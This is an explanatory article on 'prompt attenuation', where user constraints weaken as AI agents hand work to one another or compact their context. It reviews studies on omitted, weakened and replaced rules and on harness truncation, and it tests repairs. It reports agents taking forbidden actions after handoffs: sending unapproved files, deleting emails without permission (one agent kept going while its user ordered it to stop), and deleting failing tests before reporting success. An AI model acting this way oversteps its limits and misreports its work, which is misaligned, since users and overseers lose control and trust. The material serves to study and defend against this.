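# Prompt attenuation: how a human instruction loses force as it passes through a chain of AI agents

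## From prompt and review to chains of agents

Prompt attenuation is the weakening of a human instruction as it passes along a chain of AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A person writes a prompt, the first agent turns it into instructions for a second, the second writes something for a third, and the last agent may act on a text that lacks part of the request. Such chains are recent. In the first few years of chatbots and image generators, a person wrote the prompt and read the result for almost every output, so there was little chance for an instruction to get lost.

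### The prompt-and-review cycle

In the older cycle, a person writes a prompt, reads the model's answer, and writes a follow-up prompt asking it to correct any errors. Kowal's *Compound failure* calls language models' errors manageable in this loop because a person inspects each response and steers the next one.

A person who reads the answer to their own prompt catches more than factual errors, because they know what they meant, including what they left unwritten. If they asked for something short and got two pages, they can object without having to define "short".

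Some users repeat the cycle of prompting and reviewing hundreds of times. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, a law article on authorship and liability, recount the dispute over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won first prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Its creator told the US Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times. The Office still refused to register the image, but the number suggests how closely a person can direct an image generator when they inspect every output. Mukherjee and Chang write that the user of such a tool keeps "almost complete control" over its actions. Although nobody can predict the exact picture, the tool's only action is to generate images.

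*Drift No More?* (2025) includes a small demonstration of how a follow-up prompt can correct a model. Llama-3.1-8B had to keep to a fixed set of constraints, including a word limit, while later turns added stylistic requests that worked against them. It broke the word limit on the second and third turns, then complied again on the fourth, when a reminder restated the original constraints. GPT-4.1, the comparison model, kept to the constraints throughout. This single four-turn exchange with a small and now old model can't show how often models need reminding, but it does show that one reminder can be enough to correct a lapse when someone notices it.

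In the first chains, a person could still review the work between steps. *AI Chains* (2021) introduced chaining language-model steps, so that the output of one becomes the input to the next, and presented an interactive system in which users could edit both the chain and its intermediate results. People who tried it got better results and reported a stronger sense of control. People can therefore keep control of a task that is broken into steps, but they start to lose it when the steps run one after another and nobody reads what passes between them.

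### Chains that run without a reader

By 2025, Kowal writes, the conversation had shifted to agents. Agents run on the same models as chatbots, but they use tools, hand work to one another and carry out long workflows instead of going back and forth with a person. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, quote a 2023 OpenAI paper that defines agentic systems as those that "pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision".

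One of their sample instructions is to optimize supply-chain costs without introducing new vendors. The goal is lower costs, and the ban on new vendors is a constraint, a condition that limits which results or actions are acceptable. Suppose a company gives this instruction to four agents. A planner divides the job and asks a researcher to find where the company pays too much. The researcher reads contracts and price lists and reports its findings. A writer turns them into a plan of changes, and an executor sends the emails and places the orders. The person who typed the instruction sees only the final report. Whether the company ends up with a new vendor depends a good deal on whether the ban reaches the executor through the three texts the agents pass along, which no person reads.

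Each of those texts marks a handoff, in which one agent passes work to another through a message, summary, plan or file. Each handoff counts as one hop along the chain, so the executor here is three hops from the planner. Many systems are arranged around a hub instead of in a straight line like this one. An agent called the orchestrator divides the task and writes instructions for its sub-agents, and each sub-agent works on its part and reports back. A sub-agent can also brief sub-agents of its own, which adds more hops.

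An agent can act only on its context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. The executor has not talked with the person and can ask them questions only if a developer built a way to do so. The previous agent writes part of the executor's context. The harness, the software that runs a model's tool calls and decides what enters its context, determines the rest. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) follows information through such a harness. The software turns a tool's result into text and fits it to a budget before the model sees it, and later drops the older turns of the conversation. A worker's finding is lost if the worker does not pass it to whatever writes the final verdict.

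*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's action can lose all connection to what the user authorized. An orchestrator summarizes the user's task and gives a sub-agent only part of the description. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The tool accepts the credential, and the action goes ahead.

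Chains in which no human reads the intermediate work are one end of a range. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which accompanies a benchmark of delegated work with limited human intervention between steps, cautions that many deployments involve substantially more oversight and checking.

### Defining prompt attenuation

More exactly, prompt attenuation is the decline in how much the original human prompt determines what an agent does as more agents stand between them. The definition concerns the prompt's influence, which is separate from the quality of the result. Suppose we run the supply-chain agents many times with the ban on new vendors in the prompt and many times without it. If the executor behaves the same way in both sets of runs, the ban has no influence left on it, even if the agents save a lot of money. This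 is true even if the executor uses only existing vendors in both sets, because it would have done so without the ban.

The "original prompt" here has to include more than the user's first message. Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* points out that in a production system the request is most likely a conversation of several turns, and that the agent probably made some tool calls before it decided how to divide the task. Any detail from the conversation or the tool calls can change what a subtask means.

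The loss takes three forms, the simplest of which is omission, where a constraint disappears. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe how this happens to a file of research evidence. Source links, qualifiers and open questions are lost first. A summary still keeps the evidence, the measurements and the conclusion, but a summary of that summary keeps only the conclusion. Constraints often look like qualifiers, and a sentence usually still reads well without words like "at most", "only" or "unless".

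Weakening is harder to see, because the constraint stays in the text but stops constraining what agents do. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) say that a safety constraint has "operational force" when it is available at the point of action, is attached to the authority under which an agent proposes the action, can be checked against what the action would really do, and allows people to reconstruct what happened afterwards. If one of these conditions fails, the rule can still appear in the prompt, the summary and the closing explanation without constraining any action. For example, a team of coding agents may pass along a rule against deleting tests all the way to the end, but the agent that cleans up may still delete a failing test before it reports success.

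In replacement, an agent fills a gap in its instructions with its own default. Li and colleagues give a case in which an instruction not to delete anything outside the authentication module becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. The next agent then has to decide for itself which files are irrelevant. Replacement often follows omission, because an agent can't finish the work without filling in what was left out. For example, an executor that was told nothing about vendors still has to choose one for the order.

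Goals seem to survive handoffs between agents better than limits do. *MasDrift* (2026) sets out to test a pattern in which the goal survives every handoff, but the user's boundary weakens, then disappears, and an agent eventually crosses it. The loss is hard to spot from outside because work that serves the goal looks like work that follows the instruction. A damaged message does not always lead to a bad outcome, so *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) evaluates both the constraints that a handoff transmits and what the recipient does at the next stage, and allows that another safeguard may contain the effect.

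An instruction can attenuate even as its wording gets stronger. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summarizing can turn a mild preference into a strong one, with each rewrite intensifying it until the agent violates the preference the user actually had. This counts as attenuation under the definition above because the user's own words determine less of the outcome than before. The paper illustrates the mechanism but gives no measured rate. Still, the example is a good reason to judge attenuation by what agents do more than by how emphatic their notes sound.

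### A marketplace for furniture restorers

*Your Agents Are Playing Telephone*, a practitioner's post, gives an example of all three forms. The request is for an invite-only marketplace for people who restore vintage furniture, with escrow payments (a third party holds the buyer's money until the deal is complete) and at most 500 sellers at launch. A pipeline with separate agents for research, planning, design and implementation turns this into a generic two-sided marketplace with open signup, an ordinary checkout through the payment company Stripe, and an architecture for unlimited growth.

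The cap of 500 sellers appeared in the third paragraph of one agent's output but had disappeared by the planning stage. Nobody noticed the omission because the output still looked complete, and the plan called for unlimited growth instead. The invitation rule lasted longer but was weakened. One agent recorded that access was by invitation, and a later agent designed an open registration flow. The final output included both, so the rule was still written down but had no effect on the design. Direct checkout, a common requirement, replaced escrow, an unusual one. The case of "restorers" is less clear, because an agent that reads "a marketplace for restorers" cannot tell whether the word is a strict condition of entry or a rough description of the audience, so it guesses.

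According to the post, the instruction weakens because each agent has to reconstruct its meaning from the previous agent's output, which is already a compressed version. Where the text is ambiguous, models also lean towards the most common pattern in their training data, which the post calls "genericization". Its author tried to fix this by asking the agents whether they had preserved the original requirements, and they always said yes. An open marketplace and an invite-only one are both valid marketplaces, so a model that checks its own work finds no contradiction.

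Under the older cycle, this would have taken two minutes to fix. The person would look at a first sketch, see a public signup button, and type that sellers need an invitation. People miss things in review too, but this change would be hard to miss in a first draft. A person at the end of the pipeline instead gets the registration page along with a finished design that depends on it.

None of this is evidence of how often chains fail. The post includes no count of runs for the marketplace, no transcripts, and no comparison with a single agent working from the same request. That comparison matters because the post reports that genericization happens even when the constraints are in the prompt, so some of the damage might have occurred without any handoff. Only a controlled experiment could separate the damage caused by the chain from the damage caused by the model.

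### Names for the same problem

The phrase "prompt attenuation" has no settled definition and no recognized origin. Engineers have long used "attenuation" for the weakening of a signal along a cable, and the word has appeared in a few discussions related to AI. *The AI Attenuation Problem* (Newman, 2025) takes it from Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a US Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett raised the possibility that AI may attenuate content-moderation decisions from human decision-makers. Her concern was free speech, but prompt attenuation similarly involves software that puts distance between a person and a decision.

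A closer technical use is in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026). Three agents judged the same official evidence in turn, each passing its stance and reason to the next. Only the first agent saw a set of comments meant to sway the judgment. The comments shifted the first agent by 0.171, the second by 0.105 and the third by 0.078. This decay was welcome because the influence came from untrusted text and every agent could return to the evidence. A user's instruction can pass through the same kind of channel, but later agents may have nothing comparable to return to.

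*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports a related decay in online conversations among AI agents. As the replies went on, threads seeded by humans lost their distinctive features faster than other threads. The paper cautiously suggests that AI dialogue settles towards a characteristic state wherever it begins, and that the human-seeded threads changed faster because they started further from that state.

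Researchers who study the loss itself mostly use other names for it, and they differ over what is lost. Li and colleagues study the loss of safety constraints, which they call constraint drift. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "semantic drift in sequential handoffs" as a failure to preserve the sender's meaning as messages propagate. Its test chain runs from a research engineer through an advertising designer to a product manager, and the material at risk is a product report. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* uses "information attrition" and emphasizes evidence dropped by the harness. Ionescu (2026) uses "semantic erosion" in *The intent compression paradox*, an article for the technology site TechRadar.

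The same term can also mean different things in different papers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "semantic drift" for the share of a user's intent lost at each hop from user to orchestrator to specialist to tool. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) uses it for a single agent that wanders from its objective over a long run, and acknowledges that other work calls this goal drift. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift means that a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task, for instance when an agent puts its own role first.

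The choice of name matters because each name comes with its own measurements. For example, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measures how much knowledge survives a series of handoff notes, which is related to how well an instruction survives but isn't the same quantity. When a single agent drifts during a long session, there is no handoff, so its failures cannot be attributed to the chain.

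### Changed minds and narrowed permissions

An old instruction can keep too much force after a user changes their mind, which is almost the reverse of attenuation. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use "intent drift" for cases in which outdated parts of a request still influence the answer. They converted tasks with verifiable answers into dialogues in which the user's wishes change, and kept the original graders. In a calibration set of 627 cases, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more superseded and withdrawn information.

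The two problems can occur together. If a user revises a request after the orchestrator has briefed its sub-agents, the sub-agents may have an accurate copy of an outdated instruction. So in discussions of attenuation, the "original instruction" has to mean the latest version that the user stands by.

Security engineers use "attenuation" for a desirable practice, narrowing an agent's permissions each time work passes to a delegate. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a delegate can receive less authority than its parent had but never more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example that a retrieval agent's summarizing subtask should not inherit permission to write. The instruction should still arrive intact, and narrowing permissions does not ensure that. For example, an executor with access to a single purchasing account can still use it to order from a new vendor.

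## What happens to an instruction when one agent rewrites it for the next

At a handoff, the sending agent has to condense a long context into a short text. It chooses what to mention and frames it for the next agent's job. The receiving agent then has to work out what the user meant from that text alone.

Swapping one agent for another does no harm in itself. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, agents had to work out the hidden rules of small text games over eight attempts, with a new agent taking over after each one. Newcomers given the complete record of the earlier attempts did as well as a single agent that had played them all. Scores fell when newcomers got a note of at most 300 characters instead, so the loss came from writing the note. Even notes that stated every rule could fail. The designers wrote some to check that the rules fitted into 300 characters,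 and a test model could not get through the game with several of them until the designers reworded them.

A handoff also tends to pass on a decision without the doubts behind it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the step between agents as a many-to-one projection. An agent may weigh several readings of a request but send only the one it chose, so its message can be identical to one from a fully confident agent. If the first agent in the furniture marketplace guessed that "restorers" was a strict condition of entry, the planner could not tell that guess from something the user had said.

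*Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines search systems in which an orchestrator sends questions to an executor, and it also describes losses on the way back. The orchestrator may never learn that a retrieval failed unless the executor explicitly reports it. Orchestrators also place less trust in what an executor reports. In one trace, a sub-agent correctly answered that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator believed the year was 2022 and concluded that the sub-agent was wrong.

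### What a shorter text leaves out

Coding agents provide a good record of what models cut. When a session outgrows the context window, the harness has the model summarize it, discards the history, and continues the work from the summary, a process engineers call compaction. The same model usually carries on, but like an agent receiving a rewritten instruction, it can no longer read the user's own words.

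*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines 269 constraints that users gave before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary contained 81% of them. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A language model checked the summaries, and a second model from another family put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

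One hypothesis is that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the constraints, though not correctly. If the model forgets a feature, the agent may also be able to find traces of it in the code on disk, but a rule against touching some file leaves no trace. Asking the model to keep the constraints is not enough. In a separate test, the agents had three rules against cheating, and the summarization prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still dropped nearly one of the three rules on average.

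*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in handoffs between office agents. The transcripts mixed facts that the next agent needed with restrictions on the use of sensitive details, such as "for the coordinator only". The paper scored how well each survived on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-5-mini wrote the handoffs, restrictions scored 0.95 with no word limit, 0.92 under a 40-word limit and 0.69 under a 25-word limit, while facts stayed at 0.99 or above. Few real handoffs are as short as 25 words, but when Qwen3-32B wrote them, the score for restrictions had already fallen to 0.71 under the 40-word limit.

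The same team tested whether models cut restrictions because they read them as commentary around the task. Relabelling the restrictions as instructions made no consistent difference. It's fairly clear that limits on an action disappear before the facts do, but the reason is much less clear.

Ordinary prose loses detail in a similar way when agents relay it. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had agents pass along a news article about library renovations and told them to share the important parts. Names and places lasted, while hedges, quotations and attributions dropped out quickly. The hedges they tracked included a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase".

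How much is lost depends heavily on the setting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) planted rules such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in long conversations. The methods it tested kept 17% of the rules on average, far below the 81% in the coding sessions. That average includes two cruder methods that kept almost nothing, and most of the summarizing models were open-weight. The planted rules also had little to do with the conversations around them, which probably made them easier to drop. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% of the rules, depending on the setting.

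Stressing a rule helped somewhat, but most rules were still lost. When the user called a rule an important constraint, the share of rules that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b kept rose from 9% to 22% with one summarization prompt and from 24% to 38% with another.

### A constraint that stays in the text but stops binding

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* gives an example of weakening in which a user wants to send a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares the summary externally, and the approval is missing. A reviewing agent flags this. The handoff also mentions the approval, but describes it as "a formality that will be completed after" and should not block the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send action anyway.

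The approval is still missing, and the second agent could say so if asked, but it has lost the connection between the missing approval and the ban on sending. The paper uses "semantic availability" for information that remains in the text and "operational preservation" for cases where an earlier finding still restricts what the next agent may do. The second idea is close to what Li and colleagues mean by operational force.

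*The Deontic Gap* (2026) points out that "must", "should" and "have to" differ in force and in the authority they invoke, so an agent that swaps one for another changes the rule. Models react to such words, but not very precisely. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters overwhelmingly classified sentences with "must" or "have to" as obligations, even in everyday cases that involved no duty. Substituting milder words such as "recommend" or "consider" did not reliably correct this, and sometimes weakened sentences that did express a duty.

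*Facts Without Rules* tested how the wording of a restriction affects behaviour. It put the same sensitive detail into every handoff, varied only the accompanying restriction, and counted how many of 48 outputs revealed the detail.

| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 |
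| A statement that the detail is confidential | 2 | 2 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 |

These counts cover exact phrases and known aliases. A looser check that included paraphrases found more leaks but the same large drop between the second and third rows. "Please consider not disclosing" is only a polite suggestion, but unlike "use discretion," it names the action to avoid. Strong wording seems to matter less than whether the receiving agent can tell what not to do. An agent that reads about "a formality" learns that a rule exists but not what it forbids.

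Rewriting can also make a rule more effective. When GPT-5-mini worked from full information about the restrictions, with no handoff, it leaked the detail in 20 of 48 cases. With a handoff that put the restriction explicitly beside the detail, it leaked in 2. A good handoff can evidently take a rule from a long conversation and put it where the next agent will use it.

### An experiment with 1,296 blocked tasks

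To measure how often constraints lose their effect, the researchers behind *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* wrote synthetic office tasks about restricted documents, customer-data exports, external sharing, policy exceptions, audit logs and the scope of approvals. Each task has a goal, a short list of possible actions, and a blocker, an unmet condition that rules some of those actions out. They describe a blocker with four fields:

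- **Stop status:** the action may not go ahead for now.
- **Prerequisite:** what is missing, such as a security approval.
- **Owner:** who has the authority to resolve it.
- **Fallback:** what the agent may do in the meantime, such as request the approval.

Every episode has three stages. First, a reviewer with access to the full policy record identifies the blocker. A model then writes the handoff, which contains a text, a recommended action and some status fields. The researchers vary the conditions under which it is written. Finally, an executor chooses an action in a separate model call. The executor receives the handoff, the goal, notes about the circumstances and the list of actions, but not the full policy or the hidden approval state.

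The researchers instructed the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative. It should take a safe fallback if the handoff states an explicit blocker, but it need not stop for a caveat. This makes the experiment sensitive to wording, as intended, but the executor probably also takes more forbidden actions than a more suspicious one would.

The experiment covers 1,296 episodes on six model configurations: DeepSeek-V4-Pro with and without extended reasoning, two sizes of Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.4-mini. The reviewer always identified the blocker correctly, so a missed blocker cannot explain the later failures. The paper counts a constraint as "deactivated" when the handoff no longer makes the action depend on resolving the blocker. This can happen when fields are missing or when the blocker is rewritten as a caveat or a matter for later. When the handoff carried the original blocker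 forward directly, no constraint was deactivated and no executor chose a forbidden action.

The researchers then tried five kinds of rewriting. The table gives one main version of each.

| Rewriting | What the sending agent does | Constraints deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership deferral | Leaves the approval for someone downstream to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression | Summarizes over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
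| Plan assimilation | Puts the plan first and treats the blocker as a change to it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence | Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Precedent substitution | Refers to a similar earlier case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The paper's examples read like plausible office mistakes. In one example of compression, a summary omits that the approval for one ticket is not transferable, so the approval carries over to a copy of the ticket. In one of convergence, an expired exception with a different scope becomes a precedent, and the executor has to escalate only if it still has doubts.

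In plan assimilation, an agent treats redacting the vendor summary as sufficient preparation for sharing it. *MasDrift* has a rule that finished preparation does not count as the user's permission, so someone still has to approve sending the redacted summary.

For the multihop, plan and convergence rows, the model wrote both the simulated series of stages and the final handoff in a single response, so those rates describe what a model writes when it simulates a workflow. The ownership and precedent conditions used an ordinary single-stage handoff.

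The basic distinction between preserved and weakened handoffs seems sound. Five other language models rated 240 of the texts without labels showing which condition each came from. Their majority vote classed the constraint as deactivated in 1.6% of texts from the control and better-preserved groups and 90.4% from the weakened groups. Their ratings matched the paper's scoring of the owner field less closely, so the figures for that field are less certain.

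### Why the two rates do not rise together

Multihop compression deactivates more constraints than ownership deferral but leads to about half as many forbidden actions. The deactivation rate measures changes to the text, while the rate of forbidden actions measures how one executor responded to it. An executor can still have a safe option after constraints in the text are deactivated.

Which fields survive may explain part of the difference. Multihop compression lost the owner in 88.9% of handoffs and the stop status in 86.1%, but it lost the fallback in only 54.2%. An executor that still sees a fallback such as "request approval" may follow it even if nothing tells it to stop. Two milder conditions fit this explanation. Compression that preserved the handoff's structure deactivated 27.8% of constraints but lost the fallback in only 2.8% of handoffs, and no forbidden actions followed. In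 the "restart state" condition, half the constraints were inactive, the fallback always survived, and the forbidden-action rate was 1.4%.

Ownership deferral, by contrast, can give the executor a reason to proceed. In the paper's example, a memory note looks like authorization, and the executor must get approval but isn't told whom to ask. This effect on the executor is an interpretation of the example, because the researchers did not measure how often single-stage handoffs lost the owner.

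The deactivation score also has a ceiling. In a separate series of compression tests, with 48 episodes each, light summaries deactivated 25% of constraints and led to no forbidden actions. Normal handoffs deactivated every constraint and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes. Two harsher procedures also deactivated every constraint, but their forbidden-action rates were 83.3% and 79.2%. Once every constraint is deactivated, the score can't rise any further, even though executors still behave differently.

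The procedures in that series differ in framing and format as well as in the number of simulated hops, and the two harshest also describe a consensus in favour of delivery, so the results can't be attributed to length alone. A test that changed one of these factors at a time could show which is responsible for the effect.

The ranking of the rewritings is less reliable than the gap between the two rates. The researchers repeated some conditions in AutoGen and LangGraph, two common frameworks for building agent systems, with eight episodes per condition in each. Ownership deferral led to forbidden actions in six episodes in AutoGen and five in LangGraph, while multihop compression led to them in six and seven, respectively. These samples are small, but they give little reason to think that compression is generally safer.

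### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

The researchers next took 64 handoffs from the tests, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executor setups, for 128 runs per variation. Without repair, executors recognized the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

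The stop status had the largest effect. When the researchers restored everything except that field, recognition reached only 40.6%, and executors chose a forbidden action in 7% of runs. Leaving out any one of the other fields produced no forbidden actions. A related comparison used newly written handoffs and restored one field at a time. The rate of forbidden actions started at 81.2% and fell only to 73.4% when the prerequisite alone was restored. Restoring the owner reduced it to 21.9%, the fallback to 10.9%, and the stop status to zero. The weak effect of the prerequisite fits the vendor example, in which the executor already knew that the approval was missing.

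The full repair changed the description of the blocker, updated the handoff's status fields, and replaced its recommended action with the fallback. The executor therefore received both a better account of the problem and a safe recommendation, so rewording the description alone might not work as well.

Adding a check before the executor acts can also prevent the forbidden action. The researchers ran the same 64 handoffs again and asked the executor to check for visible authorization before acting. This soft check reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter prompt, a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval each reduced them to zero. Because the handoffs were unchanged, 95.3% of them still contained a deactivated constraint.

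If an evaluator looks only at the final action, the system with repaired handoffs and the system with a strict check get the same perfect score. But a repair also improves the record for everyone who reads it later, while the check protects only one decision. If an unrepaired handoff goes into a memory file, or a second executor reads it without the check, the text still describes the approval as "a formality".

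*Lost in Context Compaction* describes an experiment in which an instruction was often lost without visible effect. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 that had lost it. That leaves 47 sessions in which the rule was lost but no emails were deleted, and someone who checked only the inboxes would have counted these as successes.

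Restating the rule in the user's first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, a clear improvement. But in those 13 sessions, the agent broke a rule it had just read, perhaps because the rest of the summary still described deletion as the task.

### The agent that writes and the agent that acts

When an agent breaks a rule after a handoff, the agent that wrote the handoff text may be the cause. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models workplace rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, let them work for a while, and then asked them to break the rule. When the rule was fully visible, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes.

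Chen then had some models act on other models' summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summary, compared with 7% when it worked from its own. DeepSeek broke it in 93% of runs with its own summary and 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. GLM had looked like the more obedient model in the main test mostly because it wrote better summaries. In a further test, GLM broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen removed it from a summary and in none when he put it back.

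After compaction, violations of ordinary company policies, such as a spending limit or a required language, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of strong safety norms, such as a ban on disclosing personal data, rose by 6. Models tend to refuse requests that violate safety norms anyway, so losing the written rule has little effect. One user's particular wishes are more like the spending limit, because a model has no reason to follow them except that they are in its context.

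Results also varied widely between models in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. Across all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek-V4-Pro deactivated about two-thirds of constraints, and the larger Qwen3.5 model deactivated 16.2%. GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7% but never chose a forbidden action. In a smaller follow-up with 68 episodes per configuration, GPT-5.4 deactivated 2.9% without extended reasoning and 17.6% with it, so more reasoning evidently does not guarantee a better handoff. The headline rates of 60% and 97% come from a particular mix of models and prompts, and a developer who uses a different model should expect a different rate.

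Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, found a similar spread when they tested agents on a bank's customer checks and counted how often a fact one agent discovered failed to reach the agent that needed it. When facts had to cross two boundaries between agents, the older open model Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of 16 in a pipeline and 22 of 26 in a system with an orchestrator. The stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18. Both models did poorly on the task as a whole, so these counts are small and are weak evidence about newer models.

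One case shows why such failures are hard to trace. A bank customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position calls for extra checks. An agent finds that their dates of birth and nationalities differ, which clears the customer, but leaves this out of its report. The deciding agent then escalates the case, as the bank's policy requires for an unresolved match. In a companion case, the omitted fact is a warning sign, and the deciding agent fails to escalate. Both times, the wrong decision appears in the log of the deciding agent, which acted reasonably on the report it received.

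## What the surrounding software removes before an agent reads it

The harness can also remove text before any model summarizes it. It limits how much of a tool's output it delivers and how many turns an agent gets, and it discards old messages, usually by fixed rules that don't depend on the content.

If the supply-chain executor looks up the company's approved vendors and the harness delivers only the first part of the list, an existing vendor near the end will look new. The executor may then misapply the ban on new vendors, even if it has the ban word for word in its context.

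### One tool result on its way to a verdict

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* measures such losses in an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The researchers deliberately caused faults and recorded the activity of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent had to use the recordings to identify the program responsible. It split each investigation among several workers, and a final phase wrote the verdict.

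Say a worker asks for a list of running programs. The tool produces the full list, and the harness converts it to JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, but delivers only the first 6,000 characters. In 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, and every cut left broken JSON. It did not make these cuts for lack of space, since the largest prompt in any run filled 5.75% of the model's context window.

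The worker then acts on what it received, within a fixed number of turns. In a separate set of 554 workers, 51% stopped at exactly the turn limit, so some of the work never happened. The harness also limits how much history a worker keeps, dropping older turns. The evidence about this limit is thin and covers only its effect on the number of tokens used (the word fragments that models read and write). In one before-and-after comparison, raising the limit from 80,000 to 150,000 characters increased usage from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens, which gives developers a reason to keep histories short.

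Next, the worker had to pass its findings to the phase that writes the verdict. The harness left this to the workers, and 98 of the 554 passed on nothing. The final phase could not distinguish workers that found nothing from workers that didn't report what they found. The researchers had also turned memory off to keep the runs independent, so nothing carried over to later runs. In an ordinary product, the same setting would discard a user's corrections at the end of each session.

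### Why position decides what survives

JSON from a given tool lists its fields in a fixed order, so cutting the text at a fixed length always removes text from the later fields. The results here contained a list of programs that started during the recording, followed directly by a list of programs that were already running. Among the results that were cut, the first list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and the second in 4.7%.

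The agent was also more accurate on faults in newly started programs, where it scored between 40 and 55 out of 60, than on faults in programs that were already running, where it scored between 0 and 24. In one recording from a real deployment, the harness would have delivered 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which held the evidence pointing to the faulty program. The researchers also wrote a rule that cuts whole rows and keeps every field. When they replayed 864 recorded results through both rules, the old rule broke every result over the limit and the new one broke none.

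Other software has the same defect. Of seven agent frameworks examined, one keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and another deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three don't cut tool output at all. Only one has a tool that cuts by whole lines and tells the model it has done so.

The match between lost data and wrong answers doesn't prove that one caused the other, partly because the team had added two analysis tools when it first repaired the cut. So the researchers put the defects back one at a time in 145 runs, keeping the model, tools and task fixed. When they reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed the list naming the culprit, the agent still named the culprit in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 under the repaired harness. They had predicted that accuracy would fall, but the culprit was the busiest program in the recording and appeared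 at the top of other tables. The agent did need more tool calls, with a median of 76 instead of 53.

A less obvious culprit is harder to find another way. When the team reran the real deployment, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in none of 5 with the cut still in place. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few runs to settle the question.

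Instructions also often reach an agent through tool results, such as when it opens a policy file or a project specification. A rule at the end of a long policy file is in the same position as the late list. Its loss may also be less conspicuous, because an agent that never sees the rule can rarely infer it from anything else.

### Messages that fall out of the history

A limit on history can remove an instruction that the agent received in full and obeyed for a while. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The same wording had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent began clearing it out and kept going while she typed orders for it to stop. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction,"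 she wrote in a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

The simplest history limit keeps the last few turns and discards the rest. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues tested a version that keeps five turns. It and other crude methods kept almost none of the planted rules. In coding sessions where the rules came from the original bug reports, however, it kept 17.5% of them, because some agents had restated a rule while they worked. In one of the datasets, methods that write summaries kept about 90% of the rules from histories of 10,000 tokens, but the share fell as the histories grew towards 100,000.

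Whether a rule survives also depends on which messages the harness protects. The harness in *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, always keeps the original task prompt, along with a summary and the latest step. The coding harness that Salle and colleagues used doesn't protect that prompt, and after ten compactions about two of the three rules against cheating had disappeared from the summaries. This loss was hard to detect from task scores, which barely changed for the two models with the largest context windows when the team made compaction more frequent. The *RECAP* harness would have kept those three rules, but a condition that a user adds an hour into the session would still depend on the summary because it isn't in the original prompt.

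### Prompts for sub-agents that cannot see the request

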